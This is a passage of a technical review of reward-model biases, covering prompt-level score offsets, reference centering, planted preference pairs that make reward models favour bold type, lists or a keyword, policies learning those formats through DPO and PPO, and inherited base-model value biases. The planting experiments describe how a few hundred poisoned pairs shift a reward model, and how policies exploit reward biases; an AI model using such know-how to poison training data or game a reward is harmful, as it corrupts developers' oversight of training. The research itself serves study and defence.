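Both models rank the answers to each prompt in the same order, but the first keeps only tax answers and the second keeps mostly poems. If the developer instead accepted every answer scoring above 1.5, they would keep three answers with the first model and five with the second. Which selection is better depends on whether the first two poems are better than the last two tax answers.

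Developers select training data by reward score. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a language model for evaluating answers, compares random samples of training data with samples of the same size that a reward model selected. Selecting by score helped a lot with some datasets and less with others.

### Average scores by subject

The simplest way to look for an effect of topic is to compare the average scores for each subject. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 scientific papers from each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer to be scored was the paper's real abstract. All eight reward models tested gave the disciplines different average scores, with significant differences in 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs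 of disciplines.

With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant. The test statistics in the paper imply that discipline accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in scores for the least affected model and 18 per cent for the most affected.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models treat the disciplines most equally, but their measure doesn't support this. They divide the largest difference between two disciplines by the model's average score, so adding 10 points to every score could shrink the measure without changing how the model compares any two texts. The variance figures don't have this problem. They show that the top model on RewardBench has the second-largest differences between disciplines, and the second-ranked model has the smallest.

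The average scores of five models correlated at more than 0.8 with those of the top-ranked one, so the differences are unlikely to be random offsets. The models may have learned similar preferences, or the abstracts may differ in quality. Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good because experts wrote them all, but a mathematics abstract may be short and full of symbols, and some titles reveal more of a paper's content than others. The subjects of the prompt and the answer always change together, so either could cause a low average for mathematics.

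*Reward Auditor* (2025) finds that superficial changes to the text disturb reward models less in mathematics and code than in chat and safety. Like some other results reported by domain, this doesn't show how topic affects scores, because a model could be perfectly robust to such changes in mathematics and still score every mathematics answer too low.

### How much scores vary between prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies differences between prompts, whatever their cause. Its main data are 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of model-written answers from 0 to 4. Each prompt has four answers, and one annotator rated each answer. The researchers scored the answers with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings.

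The first measurement is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts:

share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

The share would be 1 if all answers to a prompt got the same score, and 0 if the prompt made no difference to the average score. The six models have shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. The human figure is probably too low, because noise in a single annotator's ratings adds variance within prompts. Correcting for this noise gives a human share of 0.32 to 0.55, depending on how much noise is assumed, so the models' scores may vary between prompts only a little more than human ratings do.

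Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a regression to predict each prompt's mean score from an embedding of the prompt, to see how much of this variation the prompt's content can predict. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two answers per prompt, the regression explained 7 to 31 per cent of the variance in mean scores, depending on the reward model. Topic alone may explain less, because an embedding also represents the type of task. The number of turns in the conversation and the length of the prompt explained 1 to 24 per cent by themselves.

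Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, also found that a linear model could predict a language model's average reward from the prompt alone. They used these predictions to send each prompt to a suitable language model. Because pairwise training does not constrain the offset, they expect any predictable pattern in it to come from the pretrained language model inside the reward model.

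### Attaching answers to other prompts

A prompt's mean score can be high because of the prompt itself, its answers, or how well the answers fit the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated these causes by changing the prompt and rescoring the same answers.

Attaching HelpSteer answers to random wrong prompts lowered the six reward models' scores by 1.2 to 4.0 standard deviations on average. Between 88 and 99 per cent of the answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones. The scores therefore depend strongly on whether an answer fits its prompt, and the answer's topic or style can't explain most of its score.

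Another test replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. Answers that had originally belonged to the same prompt still received similar scores, with shares of 0.47 to 0.79. This suggests that such answers share features, perhaps subject, length or style, that make them score alike even when the model isn't given the question. But the prompts with high averages were mostly not the same as before. For five of the six models, the correlation between a prompt's original mean and its mean under the generic instruction was 0.20 or less. The correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings also fell, from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so without the prompt, the differences between groups of answers had almost no relation to helpfulness.

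They came closest to measuring a pure prompt offset when they gave every HelpSteer2 prompt the same reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Any difference in score then had to come from the prompt. Correlations between these scores and the prompts' original mean scores ranged from −0.30 to 0.40, so the scores account for at most 16 per cent of the variation in those means. The test doesn't completely isolate the offset, because an empty promise of help is a worse reply to some prompts than to others.

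### Subtracting each prompt's mean score

If differences between prompts were only bias, removing them should improve a selection made across prompts. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the highest-scoring 30 per cent of the HelpSteer answers, 454 in all, and calculated their average human rating. They then repeated the selection after a correction called reference centering. Two small language models wrote six additional answers each to every prompt, the reward model scored these twelve reference answers, and the researchers subtracted their mean:

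centred score = r(x, answer) − mean of r(x, reference answers)

This changes each prompt's offset but not the ranking of its answers.

Before centering, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centering lowered the average for all six models, and every 95 per cent confidence interval for the change lay below zero.

| Reward model | Trained on | Kept answers replaced | Rating of answers removed | Rating of answers added | Change in average rating |
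|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share of answers replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

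The tax answers and poems show how this can happen. Subtracting the first model's mean score for each prompt (1.8 for tax and 0.4 for poems) leads to the same selection as the second model's. Suppose people had rated the tax answers 4, 3 and 3 and the poems 3, 2 and 0. The average rating of the kept answers would then fall from 3.33 to 3.00, because the tax answers scored higher for being better and centering would remove that information. The same thing happened with HelpSteer, where after centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated.

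Score differences between prompts therefore carry information about quality, even for the three models trained on pairs, whose training loss never compares answers to different prompts. This is probably because qualities such as accuracy distinguish good answers from bad ones both within a prompt and across prompts. A model that learns from pairs to reward accuracy will also give a higher average score to a prompt whose answers are all accurate.

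Centering removes score differences that reflect how easy a prompt is to answer well, along with any that reflect an unjustified preference for its subject. Selection gets worse whenever the first kind matters more, so the loss of quality after centering doesn't rule out bias. Scores by prompt length provide some evidence of bias. On HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, all 17 models compared scored answers to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves barely differed.

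Centering also did harm on measures other than human ratings of helpfulness. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, centering lowered the compliance of the kept answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On summaries of news articles, it led to kept summaries with less important content for five of the six models, though for one of these five the drop was well within the margin of error.

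It is unclear how much better-selected preference data improves the policy trained on it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a language model with DPO on preference data filtered by either raw or centred scores, and found no difference between the results. But neither version clearly beat the original model, so the test was too weak to detect much.

### Training for comparable scores

A developer can also train a reward model to give comparable scores in the first place. If annotators rate individual answers, the squared error for the answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

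loss = error in the differences between answers + (mean score − mean rating)²

The first part of the loss concerns the ranking within the prompt, and the second concerns the prompt's offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer. One used the full loss, one omitted the second part, and one used mean ratings from other prompts. They ran each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

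| Training target for the mean score | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the kept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own mean rating | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version without a target for the mean had the highest accuracy within prompts but selected the worst answers across prompts. A developer who relied on a standard benchmark would have chosen it. The result was similar for a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters, except that the version with the wrong means did worst.

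Measuring agreement with human raters across all prompts at once can mislead in the opposite direction. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, notes that a model and the human raters may both give higher scores to easy prompts or certain topics. Their overall agreement then looks good even if the model is poor at choosing among answers to a single prompt. Developers who use a reward model both to compare scores across prompts and to choose among answers to one prompt need to measure agreement across prompts and within each prompt.

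Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, aim for scores that permit one acceptance threshold for all prompts. They used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages to chatbots into four levels of satisfaction, from rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained a reward model on 186,000 such examples. Its score is the expected level:

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

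On 948 answers to different prompts, WildReward separated positive from negative feedback better than reward models trained on pairs. But the test labels came from the same kind of automatic sorting as WildReward's training labels, which probably gave it an advantage. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on HelpSteer, the answers it kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

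A fixed threshold can also keep a very different share of answers on new data. For each of the six models, the researchers set a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers to half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26 to 35 per cent of the answers to the other half, but for five of the models they kept 46 to 60 per cent of the answers in HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may be justified, since the HelpSteer2 answers came from other language models and may be better. Even so, a developer who applied the same threshold to a new dataset could keep twice as much data as planned.

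### When an offset affects the ranking

A bonus cancels out when comparing answers to the same prompt only if every answer gets the same bonus. But a reward model can come to tie its bonus for one kind of prompt to the format that answers to such prompts usually have. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this prompt-template bias in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

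Suppose the responses in the training data are always the type of text the prompt requests, such as a technical article or an advertisement. If the reward model scores technical articles higher in general, no training pair will correct this bias. During reinforcement learning, the policy may then answer a request for an advertisement with a technical article because it scores higher. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, but an ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

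To correct the bias, they added a second output layer that predicts an offset C(x) from the prompt, with an extra term in the loss:

penalty = η · [(r(x, chosen) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))²]

Here η sets the strength of the penalty. C(x) is subtracted from the scores before the policy is trained. The new reward model correctly scored the advertisement (−4.19) above the article (−5.76). The subtraction can't have caused this reversal, because it lowers both scores equally. The penalty may have changed what the model learned, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

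### Sorting the differences by subject

None of these experiments shows which subjects a reward model scores too high. Song and colleagues name the subjects but have no human ratings of the abstracts, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who do have human ratings, don't sort the prompts by named subject. Instead, they grouped HelpSteer2 prompts into 20 clusters by vocabulary and compared one half of the clusters with the other. The average scores of the two halves differed by at most 0.15 standard deviations, but each half contained many topics, so a high average for one topic could have offset a low average for another.

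A more informative test would label each rated prompt by subject and compare each subject's average score with its average human rating. If a model scored law answers half a standard deviation above medical answers and people rated them equally helpful, the difference would be hard to justify. The 378 prompts in the main *Poolwise* analysis are probably too few, since ten equally common subjects would have only about 38 prompts each. HelpSteer's training data contain 7,485 suitable prompts, though a fair test would need to exclude reward models trained on them, such as ArmoRM.

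## Training experiments that plant a correlation or change the base model

A reward model that overrates law answers might have learned to do so from preference data that favoured legal subjects, or it might have inherited the bias from the language model it was built on. Detecting the bias doesn't show which cause is responsible, so researchers change one thing, such as a few hundred preference pairs or the underlying language model, and retrain with everything else the same. If the resulting models differ by more than repeated training runs normally do, the change caused the difference.

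### A few hundred pairs that favour lists

Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold type or lists in a reward model's training data. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those that contained the format. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. For each amount of added pairs, they trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on 200 matched pairs.

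| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The two columns come from separate experiments. If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, the experiments used about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 planted pairs. A model trained with both kinds of planted pair favoured bold type 83 per cent of the time and lists 80 per cent.

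With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the 57.5 per cent for bold type without planted pairs as a significant bias, but it is only just distinguishable from 50. The first dose of bold type had no clear effect. The first dose of lists raised the figure from 51.0 to 71.5 per cent, which is far too much to come from the choice of test pairs. Zhang and colleagues report only one model per dose, so the variation between training runs is unknown, but both columns rise steadily with the dose.

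The makeup of the training data helps explain the small percentages. After the deletions, only the planted pairs contained the format, and the answer with the format was preferred in all of them. The two answers in each planted pair differed only in format, so the model could lower its loss on these pairs only by rewarding the format, and doing so did not raise its loss on any other pair.

The same planted pairs would have much less effect in ordinary data. Suppose a dataset already has 10,000 pairs in which only one answer contains a list, and the list wins half of them. If we add 500 pairs in which the list always wins, it wins 5,500 out of 10,500, or 52 per cent. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the best weight for lists would be ln(5,500 / 5,000), or about 0.10. The experiment is therefore a better guide to rare features, such as an unusual sentence form, than to common ones.

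*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar test for a single word. GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts both with and without the keyword "AI", and a reward model scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9 per cent of the time. Three reward models designed to be more robust also favoured that version, one of them in 96.8 per cent of pairs. These pairs are less well matched than those with lists, because the two answers had similar content rather than identical text.

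### How a policy picks up the planted format

Zhang and colleagues next used the biased reward models to select language models' answers and to train language models. In best-of-n selection, they used the reward model with both planted preferences to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Selection with the reward model trained without planted pairs also raised both shares, though usually by less.

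To study training, they chose a starting model that almost never used bold type. They trained it in three ways, always with the reward model that favoured both formats:

- **DPO in one round.** The starting model writes five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst answer to each prompt.
- **DPO in three rounds.** The procedure is the same, but each round uses 20,000 of the prompts, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next round.
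- **PPO (proximal policy optimisation).** This reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy continually on its own newly scored answers.

| | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

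The reward model can favour bold type only if some of the answers contain it. If 0.4 per cent of the starting model's answers use bold type and the answers are independent, only about 2 per cent of prompts will have a bold answer among the five. For lists, the figure is 79 per cent. One round of DPO therefore had many chances to reinforce lists but few to reinforce bold type. A very rare format can still become common over three rounds, because the first round makes bold answers slightly more frequent, which gives the reward model more of them to choose in the second.

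These results don't show how much the planted pairs contributed. Zhang and colleagues also list two models that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models without planted pairs. One, trained with repeated rounds of DPO, used bold type in 41.5 per cent of its answers and lists in 48.7 per cent. The other, trained with PPO, used bold type in 7.9 per cent and lists in 57.4 per cent. Ordinary preference data can evidently lead to as much formatting as the planted pairs did. A clean comparison would require training the same policy in the same way, once using a reward model trained with the planted pairs and once using one trained without them.

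The rising win rates are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 judges the responses on AlpacaEval 2. In matched pairs, GPT-4 favoured the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list about 76 per cent of the time, so some of the improvement may come from formatting. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76.9 to 80.5 per cent with three rounds of DPO and fell to 73.6 per cent with PPO.

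### When a planted correlation does little damage

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found that a strong planted correlation often does little damage to accuracy. They trained policies without a reward model, using DPO, KTO (a related method) and ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. They planted nine correlations in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data and tested three sizes of Llama model, for a total of 162 trained models.

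In one experiment, the correct solutions to mathematical word problems always contained "the", "number" or "in". Raising the share of such data from 10 to 90 per cent left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Accuracy fell sharply in another experiment, which used questions about a document and where the chosen answer was always "no answer". This difference makes sense because a model can still solve a problem while using the word "number", whereas declining to answer a question prevents it from answering correctly.

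However, accuracy doesn't measure how much a model relies on a spurious feature. The mathematics models may have learned to favour certain words without making more mistakes, as in the theoretical example with the more accurate estimate of quality. Shuieh and colleagues also had no condition without the planted feature, so their comparison would miss any harm already present at 10 per cent.

### A reward model that learned "not a fruit"

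In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) tied the labels to the answer's subject, whereas the experiments so far mostly planted a format or a word. Each prompt listed five foods and asked which one did not belong, as in "Cake, Pie, Ice Cream, Apple, Cookies". The chosen answer was the odd one out, and the other four foods were rejected answers.

Each reward model was based on the small language model Gemma-2b and trained on lists from a single category. For the fruit model, every list had four fruits and one dessert, sauce, vegetable or snack. Two rules fit every list: "choose the item that differs from the others" and "choose the item that is not a fruit". Lists with four vegetables can distinguish these rules, because vegetables are not fruits either, so the second rule no longer identifies the right answer.

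The five categories give 20 combinations of training and test category. Average accuracy on the test categories was 31.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Wu and Choudhury conclude that the reward models probably learned to choose anything outside the training category.

That explanation is incomplete, because a model that followed the rule strictly would do worse than chance. Take the fruit model and a list of four vegetables and one other food. In a quarter of such lists the odd item is a fruit, so the rule excludes the right answer. In the rest, none of the five items is a fruit, and the model has to guess. Its expected accuracy is:

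0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15

Accuracy on individual combinations ranges from well below this figure to far above it. The fruit model was right on only 9.1 per cent of the snack lists but on 64.9 per cent of the vegetable lists, and the vegetable model was right on 70.8 per cent of the fruit lists. Fruit and vegetables probably have similar internal vectors, so by the formula of Razin and colleagues, training that lowers the scores of fruits should also lower those of vegetables. A model that scored both low would pick out a cake among four carrots without having learned what "odd one out" means. If it gave all fruits and vegetables the same score, it would be right on 80 per cent of the vegetable lists, failing only on some of those where the odd item was a fruit.

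Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, adds unlabelled lists from the test category to the training. A second output layer, the critic, learns to tell the two categories' internal vectors apart, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. Average accuracy rose to 55.9 per cent, and all 20 combinations improved. The preference labels were the same in both versions, so the labels alone did not determine which rule the model learned. Wu and Choudhury point out that DIAL can also fail if it gives fruits and vegetables the same internal vectors, because a model can still rely on "not a fruit".

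In another experiment from the same paper, a language model rewrote Reddit posts in very formal English, and the preference labels stayed the same. Reward models trained on the formal versions were right on an average of 67 per cent of the original, informal pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models trained on the originals. This is a fairly small loss for such a thorough change of style, and some of it may be because the rewriting removed jokes or other qualities that the voters had liked.

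### Sentence forms tied to subjects

Shaib and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a link between syntax and topic. They trained language models to complete factual statements, not reward models to score answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as that Paris is in France. The facts covered four subject areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. They used a single syntactic template for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and kept its wording vague so that it gave no hint of the subject area. The country template, for example, produced sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The genre template had a different structure but was equally vague.

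Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on a training set with 21,606 such examples. They then changed the wording, the template or both, and tested whether the models could still supply the right fact. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy with prompts based on the template the model had learned for that type of fact, and the second is accuracy with prompts based on a template from another subject area.

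| Wording of the prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms, same template | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms, same template | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same template | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase, different template | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

In the first three rows, swapping the template lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 points, although the facts were the same. Larger models were no less sensitive to the swap when the training wording was used. But replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the template still matched the subject. The models were therefore responding more to the form of the sentence, or to something correlated with it, than to its meaning.

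The row with random words complicates this conclusion, because accuracy there was at most 27 per cent. Under Shaib and colleagues' own scheme for classifying such results, a model that relies on syntax should do well on both antonyms and random words. The models did well only on the antonyms, so they probably relied on a combination of sentence form and familiar vocabulary.

Ambiguous wording, rather than model error, may explain some of the accuracy lost when templates are swapped. The template was often the only indication of which fact should complete the sentence. A statement that a person "has an association with" something could end with a birthplace, an occupation or a native language. In training, the template determined which one was right, so using it was the correct strategy. When the template for genres appears with the name of a city, the model has to guess which kind of fact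 is meant. A control model trained on the same facts with randomly assigned templates would show how much accuracy depends on the planted correlation.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on existing tasks. They called a template familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. In a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 69 per cent for familiar templates and 36 per cent for unfamiliar ones. This procedure would produce a gap even if the model didn't rely on syntax, because a model that gets a prompt wrong will often still get it wrong after a few words change. The results from the models they trained themselves are much stronger evidence, because for those models they knew which templates went with which subjects.

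### What a test on reward models would need

Shaib and colleagues put the template in the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, so the template's effect would cancel out. An experiment on reward models would have to put the template in only one of two answers whose content is equally good.

The experiment would also have to vary how often answers that use the template win in different topics. A simple design would use the same prompts and answers in three training sets and change only the labels. In this invented example, each set has equal numbers of cooking and film pairs.

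| Training set | Template wins in cooking | Template wins in film |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking favours the template | 80% | 50% |
| Film favours the template | 50% | 80% |
| Control | 50% | 50% |

After training, the researchers would measure how much the template adds to the scores of new answers on both topics. If the model trained on the first set learned a separate weight for each topic, the template should add about ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 points, to cooking answers and nothing to film answers. If it learned a single weight, the template should add about 0.62 points to both, because it would win 65 per cent of all pairs. The researchers would use the second training set to check whether the pattern reverses with the labels, and the control to measure any reward for the template that came from the base model.

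The test answers should fill the template with words that were absent from the training answers, because a reward model might learn typical phrases instead of the grammatical pattern. OLMo-2's results with random words illustrate this risk. Several training runs per set would show how much the results vary by chance. Testing on a third topic, such as gardening, would show whether the reward for the template spreads to subjects where the training data had no evidence about it.

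### Which model wrote the answer

Planted correlations are cleaner than those in real preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, left the data as they were and changed only which pairs the reward model trained on. They trained 25 reward models, all based on a small Llama model, on different subsets of the same dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. This allowed them to calculate:

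counterfactual memorisation = average P(right order) when the pair is in training − average P(right order) when it is not

Suppose the models give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.90 when they have trained on the pair and 0.40 when they haven't. The difference of 0.50 means that they had to memorise this pair, because what they learned from the other pairs led them to favour the response the annotator rejected. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 fits the patterns in the rest of the data.

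They did this for PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000. They then described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. A small neural network used these features and information about the users and the models to predict how well the reward models did on each pair.

In PRISM, whose first-turn answers come from 21 language models, the most informative feature was which model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have learned it from the style or content of the text. They did much worse on a new pair if the annotator had chosen an answer from a language model whose answers the reward models usually scored low. If such a pair was in the training data, the loss was only moderate, because the reward models had memorised the exception.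 When both answers came from the same language model, the reward models fit even the training data considerably worse.

A good model's style may be a useful clue to quality, since people also tended to prefer the models that the reward models scored highest. But a policy could learn to copy the style without the quality. *One Bias After Another* proposes testing finished reward models for this reliance on style by checking whether an answer's score correlates with how likely particular language models would be to write it.

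All the answers in Community Alignment came from one model, so model identity couldn't matter. Information about the users was one of the strongest predictors, mainly because the reward models did poorly on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the reward models memorised how the dataset was collected. But the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education, and people with less schooling may have had different preferences.

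The reward models used length and compliance like general rules and applied them too widely. On new pairs, they favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorise cases where the annotator preferred a refusal or a short answer, sometimes a single word. Accuracy on the training pairs can hide this reliance on length and compliance, because a model that has memorised the exceptions gets them right but still follows the general rules on new prompts.

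Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models fitted training pairs best when users had rated one answer far above the other, which they call a misallocation of memory. The training method may partly explain this, because for PRISM they included the size of the rating difference in the training objective, which pushes the model to score those answers further apart. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models were not given such ratings directly.

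Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results are associations, not causal estimates. The retraining shows what happens when a user's pairs are left out, but not which feature of those pairs is responsible. Testing the effect of model identity would require changing it, for example by having one language model rewrite all the answers in its own style and then retraining.

### The base model as a rival source

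All these experiments trace a reward model's behaviour to its preference data. A reward model also inherits the internal vectors of the language model it is built on, which can bias it towards some answers before preference training begins.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score many possible one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, with those of communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Psychologists had compiled both groups of words.

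Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead. This reversal makes it unlikely that the reward models simply favoured words more familiar to their base model, since familiarity would have the same effect on both questions.

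The base models differed in the same way before any reward training. To find the words on which they differed most, Christian and colleagues calculated for each possible answer:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability of giving the answer and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest. Only the marker that begins bold type scored lower, because Gemma was more likely to put its answer in bold. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested. The base models therefore differ in format as well as in values, although these tests don't show whether reward models inherit the difference in format.

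The ten open reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. In a run with 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same and never closed. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families".

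To test whether more data would close the gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, the researchers trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and they estimate that about 100,000 pairs were needed to close it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones did, and their gap with the Llama-based models remained even after training on 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

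Preference data probably contain few pairs that bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where the data provide little evidence, training is likely to leave the base model's preferences mostly unchanged. In the prefix experiments of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, training on the same Reddit data led different base models to the same preference. A strong pattern in the data can therefore override the base model's preferences, at least for a feature as conspicuous as an opening sentence.

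Two reward models that give the same scores after training may both be biased, because both may have learned the same spurious correlation from the data. The data and the base model can also interact, because features that the base model represents strongly have an advantage in reward training. To measure this, researchers could train several base models with and without the planted pairs. The average effect of adding the pairs would show the influence of the data, the differences between models trained without them would show what was inherited from the base models, and variation in that effect across base models would show the interaction. Zhang and colleagues used planted pairs with only one base model, and Christian and colleagues planted none.

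## Looking for syntax and style signals inside reward models

Planted pairs and different base models can show where a reward model's bias comes from, but not what happens inside the model when it scores an answer. Many reward models are public, so researchers can search their internal vectors for a feature such as length, remove it, and score the same answers again. If the scores change, the model was using that part of the vector. Removing the feature can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it.

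### Finding a direction and removing it

As before, h is the vector that a reward model computes from a prompt and an answer, and the score is u·h. Researchers usually assume that a feature such as hedging corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that answers with more hedging lie further along it. To find the direction, they write a contrast set, which consists of answers with the feature and matching answers without it. The difference-of-means probe is the average vector of the first group minus the average vector of the second, scaled to length one:

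p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / (length of this difference)

For any new answer, p·h measures how far its vector extends in this direction. Null-space projection subtracts that part:

h_new = h − α · (p·h) · p

With α = 1, nothing is left in the direction p. A smaller α removes only part of it.

Suppose a reward model represents four answers to one question as vectors of two numbers, and its output layer has weights u = (2, −3). The hedged answers have an average vector of (4.5, 5), and the direct ones have an average of (1.5, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is p = (0.6, 0.8).

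| Answer | h | Score | p·h | h after removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 3.4 |
| Correct, hedged | (5, 5) | −5.0 | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 3.4 |
| Wrong, direct | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.7 |
| Wrong, hedged | (4, 5) | −7.0 | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.7 |

Before the removal, the wrong direct answer scores higher than the correct hedged one. After it, hedging makes no difference, and both correct answers score higher than both wrong ones. The removal also raises the reward for correctness from 2.0 to 2.7 points, because correct and wrong answers differ partly along the direction p. With a different output layer, it could have lowered that reward.

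Suppose instead that the output layer had weights (4, −3). The probe would separate hedged from direct answers just as well, but u·p would be zero, so removing the direction would leave every score unchanged. A change in scores after removing a direction is therefore stronger evidence that the reward model uses it than a probe's success in finding it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general and cites amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes a property and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

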